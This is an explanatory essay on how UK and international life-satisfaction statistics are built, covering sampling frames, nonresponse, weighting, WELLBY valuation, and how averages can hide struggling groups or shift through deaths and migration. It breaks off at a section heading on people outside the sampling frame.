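# Population wellbeing statistics and the people they hide: averages, survey coverage and possible remedies

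## How a national wellbeing figure is produced

Population wellbeing statistics summarise how well people's lives are going across a country, region or social group. Some record conditions such as income and health. Others, called measures of subjective or personal wellbeing, use what people report about their own lives, usually as a number from 0 to 10. Statistical offices turn these answers into an average and a headcount, the share of people below or above a chosen cutoff. The United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has published such figures since 2011. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines in 2013 so that national offices would ask comparable questions.

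Governments use wellbeing survey results to track national progress and, increasingly, to choose between policies. The Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of public projects, has supplementary guidance on wellbeing. But a national average can rise while some people's lives get worse, and it leaves out people the survey never reached. Who is counted depends on a series of practical decisions, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) documents in enough detail to trace from the survey question to the headline figure.

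### The questions and the bands

ONS has asked the same four questions since April 2011. The first, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", gives the person's life satisfaction score. The others ask how far people feel that what they do in life is worthwhile, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. People answer each question on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), and a higher score means lower wellbeing only on the anxiety question. In its guide to the questions, ONS advises against adding the four answers together because they measure different things, namely people's judgement of their lives, their sense of purpose and their passing emotions.

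ONS groups answers on life satisfaction, worthwhileness and happiness into low (0 to 4), medium (5 to 6), high (7 to 8) and very high (9 to 10). The bands for anxiety are very low (0 to 1), low (2 to 3), medium (4 to 5) and high (6 to 10). To set the bands, ONS drew on interviews in which researchers asked people how they had picked their number and what they would call a high, low or average rating. Official figures for low life satisfaction therefore include people who answer 4 but not those who answer 5, so the choice of cutoff affects how many people are counted.

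Interviewers ask the four wellbeing questions early, straight after collecting basic facts about the household, so that talk of illness or unemployment does not affect the answers. The questions take about a minute and a half in total.

### From the population to a sample

The target population, meaning everyone the statistic should describe, is adults aged 16 and over in the UK. ONS samples them through the Annual Population Survey (APS), which is built mostly from the Labour Force Survey (LFS), the source of the official unemployment rate. The LFS interviews each selected household in five waves, 13 weeks apart. The APS combines the first and fifth waves from four successive quarters, so that no household counts twice, and adds local samples in England and Wales. ONS (2026) gives the size of the APS as about 80,000 households and 175,000 people a year. A third local sample, in Scotland,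 supplied more than half of the Scottish data until the Scottish Government stopped paying for it. The last cases from that sample leave the dataset at the end of 2026.

ONS picks households from four lists, called sampling frames (ONS, 2025). For most of Great Britain it uses Royal Mail's Postcode Address File, minus the addresses that receive a lot of post, which are probably businesses. It uses telephone directories in the thinly populated far north of Scotland and a separate address register in Northern Ireland. The fourth frame is a list of National Health Service housing that dates from 1992. Each quarter ONS draws a systematic sample from these lists. Since October 2023 the sample has included about 25,800 addresses from the Royal Mail file, some 80 Scottish telephone numbers and nine units of NHS housing.

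People missing from the sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws its sample, have no chance of selection. Statisticians call this undercoverage when those people belong to the target population. The largest gap in the British frame is communal establishments such as care homes and prisons. A residence rule also applies within private households. A person belongs to an address if it is their main one or if they have lived there for more than six consecutive months, and stops belonging after being away for more than six months.

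### From the sample to answers

Most of the households that ONS selects do not take part. For January to March 2026, ONS reported a UK response rate for the LFS of 25.5% across all five waves. The rate was 34.2% in Wave 1 and 20.5% in Wave 5, the two waves used in the APS. Of eligible households, 42.4% refused outright, and interviewers failed to contact another 12.8%. Any failure to get an answer from someone in the sample is called nonresponse, and the loss of people between one wave and the next is called attrition.

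The wellbeing figure also leaves out people whose survey answers come from someone else. When a member of the household is out, LFS interviewers accept a proxy report, in which a partner, parent or other adult answers on that person's behalf. Proxy reports made up 36.6% of responses for people aged 16 and over in the first quarter of 2026. ONS accepts them on matters such as whether someone has a job, but not on feelings such as how satisfied they are with their life. The wellbeing figure is therefore based on far fewer people than the full survey. When the APS was larger, ONS (2018) counted about 320,000 respondents a year, of whom only about 150,000 gave valid wellbeing answers; children and proxies accounted for much of the difference. Only about 1% of people who are asked a given wellbeing question decline to answer it.

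### What weighting can repair

The people who answer are not a miniature of the country, so ONS gives each of them a weight, roughly the number of people for whom that respondent stands. If person *i* has score *x* and weight *w*, then

weighted mean = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

and the low share is the total weight of people scoring 0 to 4, divided by the total weight of everyone who answered.

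ONS builds the weights in stages. It starts with a design weight, which reflects each household's chance of selection. It then adjusts for nonresponse and housing tenure (whether people own or rent their home), though the nonresponse model covers only Great Britain. Finally, it scales the weights until they add up to known population totals by age, sex and local area, a step called calibration. For instance, the weights of all 18-year-old men in the LFS sum to the estimated number of eligible 18-year-old men in the country. The wellbeing questions have a separate set of weights, which gives zero to anyone who did not answer personally and correspondingly more to adults of similar age, sex and area who did.

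In an invented town of 1,000 people, a majority of 900 have a life satisfaction score of 7.5, a minority of 60 have a score of 6.0, and 40 people outside the sampling frame have a score of 4.0. The true mean is 7.27. A survey approaches everyone on the frame, and half of the majority (450 people) but only a quarter of the minority (15 people) answer. The raw mean of their answers is 7.45. If everyone in the minority is a young renter and nobody in the majority is, weighting by age and tenure counts each majority respondent as two people and each minority respondent as four. This lowers the mean to 7.41, the true mean for the 960 people on the frame.

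Weighting does not correct the mean if the minority have the same mix of ages, sexes, neighbourhoods and tenures as everyone else. Every respondent then gets the same weight, and the mean stays at 7.45. Weighting relies on people who answer resembling those who do not *within* each weighting class. A sociable 30-year-old tenant who opens the door is a poor match for a lonely one who never does, and weighting cannot adjust for this difference directly because there is no population total for loneliness.

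The 40 people who are not on the list do not affect the result in either case. ONS could scale the 960 up to 1,000, but that would only assign the missing 40 the average score of people on the list. The published share of people with low scores in this town would be 0%, while the true share is 4%.

Weights also go out of date. The notice *Annual Population Survey Quality* on Nomis, the ONS website for local labour market data, warned that ONS had not updated the APS weights in line with those of the LFS, which left the APS less representative of the current population.

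### The current headline figures

In the first quarter of 2026, mean life satisfaction in the UK was 7.5 out of 10, and 5.0% of adults reported low life satisfaction, according to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). Whether these figures show an improvement depends on the baseline. ONS assesses long-term change against five years earlier, which currently means during the pandemic. Both measures have improved since then, from a mean of 7.3 in the first quarter of 2021 and a low share of 6.4% in the second quarter. Compared with the first quarter of 2019, the low share is stable, but the mean is significantly down from 7.7.

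The mean can change when the low share does not. If one person's score falls from 9 to 7, for example, the mean falls but the share of people with low scores stays the same. ONS therefore publishes the bands next to the mean, as a rough indication of how spread out the answers are.

### The lost accreditation

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) can accredit UK official statistics after checking them against a code of practice for trustworthiness, quality and value. The wellbeing figures gained this accreditation in 2014, when it was called National Statistics status. On 9 October 2024, OSR's director general agreed to ONS's request to suspend it (Humpherson (2024), in *Suspension of the accredited official statistics status*). ONS had written to the regulator that the APS was robust for national and headline regional estimates, but it raised concerns about smaller groups, such as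 the residents of a single local authority, and conceded that the weighting needed review. ONS went on publishing the quarterly national figures but paused the annual release, which included the local ones. It told users this was because it could no longer provide estimates at that level of detail.

The labels since then have been inconsistent. The release page for ONS's *Quarterly personal well-being statistics, May 2026* (2026) and the matching page on the government's main website both describe the figures as accredited. The equivalent government page for February 2026 labels them only "official statistics". The regulator's register, OSR's *Cancelled or suspended accreditations*, listed personal wellbeing as suspended since October 2024. The register did not include it among the statistics that had regained accreditation, so the May label was almost certainly a mistake.

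On 11 August 2026, two ONS directors wrote that outputs from both surveys would become plain "official statistics" and that ONS would not seek to have them accredited again (McKeown and Woolford (2026), in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*). In response, the regulator changed the accreditation of "Personal Well-being in the UK" from suspended to cancelled. Humpherson, in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, attributed the change to the length of the suspension and ONS's decision not to reapply, not to doubts about quality.

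McKeown and Woolford also pointed to a recovery in the LFS, where the number of responses is back near its pre-pandemic level. Part of that recovery came from drawing a larger sample, and ONS acknowledged in its quality update that response rates remain below their earlier level. More interviews reduce the random error in an estimate but do little to correct the bias from missing the kind of household that always refuses. ONS hopes to do better with a replacement, an annual online survey that OSR (2026) calls the TLFS Plus. But people tend to rate their lives differently online than on the telephone, so the switch may itself change the figure.

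### What the OECD recommends

The British questions are close to the international standard but not identical. The updated guidelines of the OECD (2025) propose a core module of three questions, which takes about a minute:

- how satisfied people are with life as a whole these days
- how far they feel the things they do in life are worthwhile
- how they would rate their average pain over the past seven days, from none to the worst imaginable

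To enter the core module, a question had to be short, statistically sound across population groups, consistent with existing practice, and useful for policy in a way the other questions were not. If a survey has room for only one question from the module, it should be the first. The pain question replaces a general question about mood and covers both psychological and physical pain, on the grounds that medicine no longer draws a sharp line between them.

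The guidelines also recommend that offices publish the mean for life satisfaction, the share of people at 4 or below, and measures of inequality such as the standard deviation or the ratio between the top and bottom fifths of outcomes. The September 2026 ONS bulletin gives the first two but neither of the inequality measures. Nothing on the OECD's list accounts for people who gave no answer, since the recommended mean excludes missing values.

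### Where people drop out

| Step | Who drops out of the UK figure | What weighting does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Children under 16 | Nothing; the figure describes adults |
| Sampling frame | People in most communal establishments, people with no postal address, armed forces in barracks | Nothing |
| Random selection | Households that the draw passes over | Selected households represent them, with a calculable margin of error |
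| First interview | Households that refuse or that interviewers cannot reach | Similar respondents count for more |
| Later waves | Households that leave the survey | Similar respondents count for more |
| Answering in person | Adults whose relatives answer for them | Similar adults who answered in person count for more |
| The question itself | The 1% or so who decline it | The mean leaves them out |
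| Publication | Groups with too few respondents | They count in the national figure but get none of their own |

A person can be included at several of these steps and still be left out at a later one. The LFS counts a student in a hall of residence as part of the parents' household, and a parent will often answer the interviewer's questions on the student's behalf. The parent's answers count towards the employment statistics but not the life satisfaction figure, which instead gives slightly more weight to someone of the same age who was at home to answer.

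## How an average can rise while some people suffer

A national mean combines groups of very different sizes, and small groups have little effect on it. If group *g* makes up a share *p* of the population and has a mean score *m*, then

mean = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + …

where the shares add up to 1. Figures for 2013 from KSH, Hungary's statistical office, show the sum at work. From the poorest fifth of the population to the richest, mean life satisfaction was 5.1, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.9. Each fifth has a share of 0.2, so the overall mean is 6.06, or 6.1 after rounding, which is the figure KSH gives.

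Now suppose that the shares stay fixed, so that nothing changes except people's scores. A group of share *p* loses *d* points on average, and everyone else gains *r*. The mean changes by (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*, so it rises as long as

*d* < *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of people outside the group for each person in it. If the group is a tenth of the population, that number is nine, so the mean can still rise when the group's average loss is almost nine times the average gain of everyone else.

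| Group's share of the population | Loss at which the mean stops rising, if everyone else gains 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points |
| 5% | 3.8 points |
| 2% | 9.8 points |

For groups smaller than about 2%, the limit is more than 10 points, the full length of the scale, so the mean would rise even if every member of the group went from 10 to 0.

### Three policies in the example town

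Suppose the council of the invented town can ask all 1,000 residents, including the 40 a survey would miss, and has to choose between three policies.

| | Now | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Minority (60) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Outside the frame (40) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean on a full count | 7.27 | 7.35 | 7.37 | 7.29 |

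Under policy A, the mean rises by 0.08 even though the 10% of the town who were least satisfied to begin with each lose a full point. That is more than twice the 0.46 points that moving from unemployment into work adds in a worked example in HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), excluding any effect of the extra income. Policy C also raises the mean, because 60 people gain a point and only 40 lose one.

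Policy B harms nobody and has the highest mean, but it leads policy A by only 0.02 points. If policy A gave the majority 0.23 points instead of 0.2, its mean would be about 7.38 and it would rank first, even though the other 100 people would fare the same as before.

### A Canadian case

Something similar but milder happened in Canada. *Trends and patterns of life satisfaction and its relationship with social support* (Su, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2022) analysed ten years of a national health survey that asks people aged 12 and over to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Between 2009 and 2018, the national mean rose from 8.01 to 8.12, and the share of people scoring 6 or less fell from 12.4% to 11.3%. In Prince Edward Island, the smallest province, the mean fell from 8.29 to 8.17 over the same period, and the share scoring 9 or 10 fell from 48.1% to 42.0%.

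The island has about 0.4% of Canada's population. If every islander had answered 0 in 2018, the national mean would still have risen, to about 8.09. Su and colleagues write in their abstract that scores increased "both at national and provincial levels", which overlooks the island.

The evidence of a real decline there is weak, however. The confidence intervals for the two shares overlap (43.7% to 52.6% in 2009, and 37.8% to 46.3% in 2018), and the island's mean was back up at 8.30 in 2015. Even in 2018, islanders were slightly more satisfied than the average Canadian. The national rise was also uneven, with the mean jumping from 8.00 to 8.14 between 2014 and 2015 and hardly moving in the other years. Such a sudden jump may be partly due to a change in the survey.

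People in their twenties saw little of the national gain. In the same data, their mean life satisfaction rose only from 8.10 to 8.11, while it rose from 8.31 to 8.52 among people aged 12 to 19. More recently, *Declining Life Satisfaction and Happiness Among Young Adults in Six English-speaking Countries* (Twenge and Blanchflower, 2025) reports eleven studies in which young adults' life satisfaction and happiness fell over roughly the past decade, in countries including Canada, the United States and the UK. Trends among older adults were less uniform, so a mean for all ages can understate the decline among the young.

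### The British mean and the low share

In the UK, by contrast, ONS figures show that the mean fell by 0.2 points between early 2019 and early 2026, while the low share, now 5.0%, did not change significantly.

People with low scores cannot account for much of that fall. For 5% of adults to lower the mean by 0.2 on their own, they would have to lose 4 points each, and someone who scores 4 or less has at most 4 points to lose. Most of the decline must therefore have come from people who still score 5 or more. For example, the mean would fall by 0.2 if one adult in five answered 8 instead of 9.

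The share of people with low scores can stay stable while those people get worse off, because it does not change when someone falls from 4 to 1. Another measure of distress worsened over much of the same period. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) gives the share of adults with some evidence of depression or anxiety, based on a standard health questionnaire, as 19.7% in 2018 to 2019 and 24.6% in 2023 to 2024.

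During the pandemic, by contrast, the mean and the bottom of the distribution worsened together. *How has UK wellbeing changed over time?* (O'Sullivan, 2024) compared the survey years 2018/19 and 2020/21. Mean life satisfaction fell from 7.71 to 7.39, and the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, rose from 2.98 to 3.24. If everyone's score had fallen by the same amount, the variance would not have changed. O'Sullivan found that more people were reporting low scores. The median, the score of the person in the middle, was 7.5 in both years, so an office that published only the median would have reported no change.

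The region that counts as worst off can also depend on the measure used. In the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK wellbeing flatlining, new research shows* (2026), London has the lowest mean of any UK region, at 7.41. But Wales and North West England have the largest share of adults scoring 5 or less, at 14%, compared with about one in eight nationally. A government that wanted to help the least satisfied region would have to choose between the two measures.

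### The WELLBY

These differences affect public spending when governments put a price on life satisfaction. British officials do this with the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

To use it, an analyst first estimates how much a policy changes people's life satisfaction, ideally from a randomised trial. The analyst then multiplies that effect by the number of people affected, the number of years it lasts and the price of a WELLBY. In one of the Treasury's illustrations, 10,000 young people start a volunteering programme and 4,000 finish it. Each of the 4,000 gains 0.4 points for a year, which makes 1,600 WELLBYs, worth £20.8 million. Officials adjust the price to the year of the appraisal, discount effects in later years at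 1.5% a year, and consider the result alongside the policy's costs and other benefits.

In a population of fixed size, the number of WELLBYs gained in a year is the change in the mean multiplied by the number of people. The ranking of the town's policies is therefore the same as before:

| | WELLBYs gained | WELLBYs lost | Net | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 180 | 100 | 80 | £1,040,000 |
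| Policy B | 100 | 0 | 100 | £1,300,000 |
| Policy C | 60 | 40 | 20 | £260,000 |

A difference in cost can easily erase policy B's lead over policy A. If B costs £300,000 a year more, A has the higher net value, even though A lowers satisfaction by one point for each of the 100 least satisfied people in town.

This plain sum gives a point the same value whoever gets it. HM Treasury states this assumption in its guidance, along with the assumption that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8. (Whether the steps on the scale are equal is a separate measurement problem.) The Treasury gives extra money more weight when it goes to people who have little, because it matters more to them. In its example of a young person from the poorest fifth of households who finds work, it multiplies the £10,456 gain in income by 2.4, to £25,094, then adds £5,980 for the gain in life satisfaction,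 with no multiplier.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) keeps this difference. An analyst can weight changes in a group's income by

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5. There is no corresponding formula for people with low life satisfaction, so a well-paid person who scores 2 gets no extra weight for being miserable.

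People who lose out have some protection besides the weights. HM Treasury tells officials not to choose projects only by their ratio of benefits to costs, and asks them to consider how the effects fall on different groups. The 2021 wellbeing guidance advises them to look beyond averages and find out who will be worst affected, though it adds no new method for weighting the effects on those people. Under policy A, ministers should therefore learn that 100 people lose a point each. But they would also see a single benefit figure of £1.04 million, from which the analyst has already subtracted those losses, and they would have to decide how much more the losses should count.

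The Treasury does not appear to be in a hurry to change this. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance, according to the parliamentary record in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). Reeves pointed to the 2021 version and the new Green Book, and agreed only that a minister would discuss further improvements.

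### The case for the mean

The mean has advantages. Everyone who is counted has equal influence on it, so a point gained by a cleaner raises it as much as a point gained by a banker. Valuations based on what people would pay lack this property, because richer people can pay more. The mean is also simple enough for anyone to check and, unlike the low share, responds to changes anywhere on the scale.

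Surveys can also estimate the mean precisely. Given the variance O'Sullivan found for 2018/19, a simple random sample of 1,000 people gives the mean to within about 0.11 points, with 95% confidence. If the true share of people with low scores is 5%, the same sample gives that share only to within about 1.4 percentage points. Two such surveys could detect a fall of 0.2 points in the mean but could easily miss a rise in the low share from 5% to 6%, which would mean a fifth more people with low scores.

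Maximising the mean does not necessarily favour people who are already doing well. An extra pound raises life satisfaction more for poor people than for rich ones, so the Resolution Foundation's *Happy now* (2019) argues that policymakers who want to raise average wellbeing should favour redistribution. The same report found that losing a job lowers wellbeing by considerably more than finding one raises it, so a policy that takes a job from one person and gives it to another lowers the mean, other things being equal. HM Treasury cites evidence that people with low wellbeing gain more than others from cultural activities and time in green spaces.

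This argument works only when the worst off are cheap to help, and some of them are not. In Ireland, people who could not work because of long-standing health problems had a mean life satisfaction of 5.8 in 2025, while retired people had a mean of 8.0 (Central Statistics Office, 2026). Suppose that raising a person's score by one point for a year cost £20,000 in the first group and £5,000 among retired people. A government that wanted the highest possible mean would spend the £20,000 on four retired people.

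## Averages that rise because the population changed

The same 1,000 people live in the town before and after each of the three policies. But in real populations, people die, arrive, move away or enter care homes, which can change the average even if nobody's life gets better or worse. Statisticians call this a composition effect.

### Splitting a change in two

Let *p* and *m* again be a group's share and mean score, with 0 marking the earlier year and 1 the later. Then

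change in the mean = sum over groups of *p̄*(*m*₁ − *m*₀) + sum over groups of *m̄*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

where *p̄* and *m̄* are the group's share and mean score averaged over the two years. The first sum is the within-group part, which comes from changes in the groups' scores. The second is the between-group part, which comes from changes in their sizes. Together they equal the total change exactly.

Suppose 1,000 people in a district have an average score of 7.5, and 20 of them, who each score 3.0, move into institutions that the survey does not cover. The remaining 980 have a total score of 7,500 − 60 = 7,440, so the household average rises to 7.59. If we treat the 980 who stayed and the 20 who moved as two groups, the within-group part is zero because nobody's score changed. The between-group part is 0.02 × (7.59 − 3.0) = 0.09, which is the whole increase.

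A programme that lifted all 20 people from 3.0 to 7.5 would have raised the average by the same amount. So would several other events:

| What happens to the 20 people | Household average | Average for the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They stay and their score rises to 7.5 | 7.59 | 7.59 |
| They enter institutions and still score 3.0 | 7.59 | 7.50 |
| They enter institutions and fall to 2.0 | 7.59 | 7.48 |
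| They emigrate and rise to 4.0 | 7.59 | 7.52 |
| They die | 7.59 | Depends on how one scores a death |

If 50 of the 1,000 people scored 4 or less at the start, including these 20, the low share in households also falls, from 5.0% to 3.1%.

The split is only reliable if the groups are well chosen. Suppose an analyst knows people's ages but not who moved. The district has 50 residents over 80, made up of the 20 who leave and 30 others who score 7.0. When the 20 leave, the mean for over-80s rises from 5.4 to 7.0. An analyst who splits the population at age 80 would attribute only 0.03 of the 0.09 increase to the smaller number of over-80s and 0.06 to higher satisfaction among them, even though none of them has become more satisfied.

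### Older Americans

Surveys in many countries find that average life satisfaction reaches a low at around 40 and then rises with age. Some researchers call this the paradox of wellbeing, because old people are more likely to lose their health, spouses and friends. *The Age Profile of Life-satisfaction After Age 65 in the U.S.* (Hudomiet, Hurd and Rohwedder, 2020) tested whether people grow more satisfied after 65 or whether dissatisfied people disappear from the data.

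The analysis uses data from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of about 20,000 Americans over 50 conducted every two years. Since 2008, participants have rated how satisfied they are with their life as a whole on a five-point scale from "not at all" (1) to "completely" (5). The analysis covers 48,614 answers that 15,183 people aged 65 or over gave between 2008 and 2016.

When the researchers compared people of different ages, mean satisfaction rose from 3.89 at age 65 to 3.96 at 89. They then took everyone who answered in two consecutive rounds, calculated the average two-year change at each starting age, and joined these changes end to end. This line falls from 3.91 at 65 to 3.52 at 89, a drop of nearly half a standard deviation. Satisfaction hardly changes between 65 and 75, then falls faster and faster.

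One reason for the difference is that dissatisfied people die sooner. Across ages 51 to 89, 7.3% of people who gave one of the three lowest answers died within two years, compared with 4.4% of those who were very or completely satisfied. Others stop answering for different reasons. Hudomiet and colleagues report how satisfied people aged 65 and over had been in one round according to what happened to them by the next:

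| By the next round | Share of people | Earlier satisfaction | Contribution to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered again | 83.1% | 3.96 | |
| Had died | 8.1% | 3.73 | 69% |
| Were alive but gave no interview | 4.9% | 3.88 | 14% |
| Had a proxy because of cognitive limitations | 2.1% | 3.84 | 9% |
| Gave an interview but did not answer this question | 0.8% | 3.75 | 6% |
| Had a proxy for another reason | 1.1% | 3.92 | 2% |

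The last column gives each group's share multiplied by the gap between its earlier score and 3.96, as a percentage of the total. On this calculation, deaths account for about two-thirds of the bias and other losses for the rest. Among people aged 85 and over, deaths account for slightly less, 58%, because this group is much more likely to need a proxy for cognitive reasons (6.8%, compared with 0.7% of those aged 65 to 74).

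Together, these small gaps account for most of the difference between a fall of 0.39 points and a rise of 0.07. People who answer again start out more satisfied than their age group as a whole, by 0.02 points at 65 to 74, 0.03 at 75 to 84, and 0.07 at 85 and over. Over the twelve two-year steps from 65 to 89, the gaps add up to roughly 0.4 of the 0.46 points. Differences between generations or rounding may explain the rest.

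Nobody in the data was followed from 65 to 89, so the falling line joins the experiences of different people. The scores of people in their late sixties hardly changed, which counts against two other explanations for the fall, a bad decade for the whole country and people answering differently once they have heard the question several times. Either should have lowered those scores too. The line may understate the decline, because it leaves out the last change before death. *Increasing longevity and life satisfaction* (Nemitz, 2021) reviews evidence that satisfaction drops steeply over roughly the last three to five years of life.

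### Does dissatisfaction shorten lives?

Dissatisfaction may not itself cause earlier death. In the American data, people who score one point lower on satisfaction are 2.3 percentage points more likely to die before the next survey round. When Hudomiet and colleagues control for health and other circumstances, the difference shrinks to 0.3 percentage points and is no longer statistically significant. Song, Tay and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in their study of 6,073 older adults in Singapore, *Happy people live longer because they are healthy people*.

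The evidence is mixed. *Association between subjective well-being and all-cause mortality among older adults in China* followed 13,282 people aged 65 and over for an average of 16.5 years. People with higher wellbeing had a 15% lower risk of death after adjustment for many other factors.

The survivors are more satisfied on average than the original group, whether dissatisfaction shortens lives or poor health causes both dissatisfaction and early death.

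Poor health and bereavement also explain part of the decline among survivors. Becoming widowed is associated with a drop of 0.19 points, and going from good to poor health with a drop of 0.22. Controlling for such events reduces the estimated decline after 65 by about a third.

### Evidence from Australia

Segerstrom, Combs and colleagues (2016), in *The happy survivor?*, found that satisfaction rose with age among 4,458 Australians aged 50 and over, even after correcting for deaths in three ways. They filled in the scores that people who died might have given, adjusted for the loss of those people, and used a pattern-mixture model, which estimates separate paths for people who stay and people who leave and then combines them. Deaths did affect the overall height of the satisfaction curve, particularly above age 70.

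The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Australian sample starts at 50, so it includes people approaching retirement. In the American data, average satisfaction rises fastest between 57 and 65, ages that the analysis of people over 65 leaves out. The Australian sample also had fewer deaths, with 546 over nine years according to *Variability Modifies Life Satisfaction’s Association With Mortality Risk in Older Adults*, compared with about 3,200 in the American analysis. A curve fitted to everyone over 50 can slope upwards even if satisfaction falls among people in their eighties.

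Wooden and Li's *Ageing, Death and Life Satisfaction* used the same Australian household survey and found such a fall. Satisfaction varied little between the ages of 25 and 65, then dropped quite sharply in old age. The decline began many years before death, so approaching death did not fully explain it.

The choice of statistical model also matters. Hudomiet and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues (2017) found satisfaction rising with age in the same American survey. They attribute the difference to their own model, which accounts directly for deaths and missing answers.

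Some researchers still think that people become happier as they age. In PRB's *Happily Ever After?*, the sociologist Anthony Bardo argues that older people give up what makes them unhappy and concentrate on what is good. Rohwedder replies that if the least happy die or leave the survey, those who remain "will appear happier at advanced ages, but they did not become happier". Both could be happening, but the American and Australian panels together make a real rise after about 75 unlikely.

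### When people live longer

Composition effects can also make progress look like decline. If better medicine had saved the 20 people who scored 3.0, the district's average would have been 7.50 instead of 7.59, and an agency that cared only about the average would have counted their survival as a loss.

Nemitz sets out a measure that avoids this by adding up satisfaction over a whole life:

total life satisfaction = sum over years lived of (satisfaction that year − score for being dead)

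An extra year then counts as a gain whenever the person's satisfaction is above the score assigned to death. One difficulty is choosing this score. A year at a satisfaction of 3 adds 3 points if being dead counts as 0, but subtracts 1 if it counts as 4.

Nemitz herself objects that the sum treats the steps between scores as equal, although survey answers usually establish only their order. She therefore relied instead on average satisfaction by time to death and on satisfied life expectancy at 60, which combines death rates with the share of people satisfied at each age to give the number of satisfied years a 60-year-old can expect. In West Germany, the number of satisfied years people could expect rose substantially between 1985 and 2011. But the share of their remaining life that they spent dissatisfied also rose, and people in their last five years of life were much less satisfied in 2011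 than in 1985.

Nemitz concludes that longer lives were not more satisfied lives overall. That conclusion assumes that 60-year-olds care more about the proportion of their remaining years they spend satisfied than about the number of satisfied years. Someone who would accept two more bad years for one more good one would judge the change differently. Calculating satisfied life expectancy also requires choosing a cutoff between satisfied and dissatisfied, because the German survey's scale from 0 to 10 has none.

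### People who move

Migration changes a population's average when the people who leave or arrive score differently, on average, from the rest. If newcomers make up a share *e* of the new population and score *d* points below existing residents on average, the overall average falls by *e* × *d*. For example, newcomers who make up 1% of a country and score one point lower reduce its average by only 0.01 points.

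Only a great deal of migration could explain a change like the 0.2-point fall in the British mean since early 2019. Newcomers would have to make up a tenth of the population and score 2 points below everyone else. Emigration has similarly modest effects. On Hungary's 2013 figures, losing half the poorest fifth would have raised the national mean by about 0.11 points, provided those who left were typical of the group.

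The kinds of people who leave vary from place to place. In Latin America and in central and eastern Europe, dissatisfied people are more likely to say they intend to move. Across 35 countries in Europe and Central Asia, however, the least and the most satisfied people are the most likely to say so, which means emigration could raise or lower the average, although many people who intend to leave never do.

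The Migration Policy Institute's *Does Migration Increase Happiness?* describes Gallup surveys of some 36,000 migrants from more than 150 countries, who generally reported more life satisfaction and fewer negative emotions after moving. A summary of the paper puts the average improvement in their life ratings at 9%. Neither country's average captures this gain properly, because the country of origin no longer counts the migrants and the destination counts them only after they move.

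Districts are more prone to this effect than countries, because a large part of their population can change within a few years. Suppose rents rise in the example town and the minority of 60, who score 6.0, move away. Sixty newcomers who score 7.5 take their homes. If everyone is counted, the town's mean rises from 7.27 to 7.36, almost the same as under policy B (7.37), where the gains are real. The town's figures cannot show whether the original 60 are better or worse off, because that depends on where they went.

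### Simpson's paradox

A trend that appears in every group can reverse when the groups are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and migration can produce it. For example, two countries have 1,000 people each, and the average wellbeing score is 5.0 in the first and 7.0 in the second. One hundred people who score 5.5 move from the first country to the second, and their scores rise by 9%, to about 6.0.

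| | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | 5.00 | 4.94 |
| Destination | 7.00 | 6.91 |
| Both together | 6.00 | 6.03 |

Both national averages fall although nobody is worse off. The migrants were more satisfied than the average person in the country they left and less satisfied than the average person in the country they joined. In this case the combined figure correctly rises, because 100 people have gained half a point each and everyone else's score is unchanged.

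The combined figure is misleading for older Americans. Among people who answered in two consecutive rounds, mean satisfaction fell over two years from 3.94 to 3.92 for those aged 65 to 74 in the first round, from 3.97 to 3.93 for those aged 75 to 84, and from 4.03 to 3.97 for those aged 85 and over. Yet in both rounds, the older groups were more satisfied than the younger ones.

Breaking an average down by group gives a more accurate picture when the people in each group stay the same, but it can mislead when people move between groups.

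### Real changes and misleading ones

Whether a composition effect misleads depends on what the average is used to claim. After people die or emigrate, the new average correctly describes those who remain. A council needs that average to plan services for its current residents, but would mislead people by citing the rise as evidence that its policies have made residents more satisfied.

People who move into a care home in the same country still belong to the target population, so if their leaving raises the household average, that rise is an error in the national figure. Including care home residents in the survey would remove the error. Deaths are harder to deal with, because no survey can recover the missing scores.

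A change in group shares can also reflect real improvements in people's lives. Suppose that 950 people with jobs score 7.5 and 50 unemployed people score 6.5. All 50 find work and each gains 0.46 points, the Treasury's figure. The mean rises by 0.023, all of it a real gain. But the formula splits this into a between-group gain of about 0.05 and a within-group loss of about 0.03, because the 50 newcomers, at 6.96, lower the average for people with jobs. Anyone who dismissed the between-group part as an artefact would wrongly conclude that workers had become less satisfied, although none of them had.

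The formula is therefore easiest to interpret for groups that people cannot move between, such as those defined by year of birth. Even then, deaths and departures can change who is in each group. Following the same people avoids this problem for those who stay. Tracing those who leave helps show whether the average rose because people's lives improved or because the leavers were no longer counted.

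## People outside the sampling frame

People who move into a care home usually drop out of the sampling frame, and many others were never in it. Surveys deliberately exclude some groups because they live in institutions or have no home. They also miss people unintentionally, because address lists are never fully up to date with where people sleep.

### Who is missing

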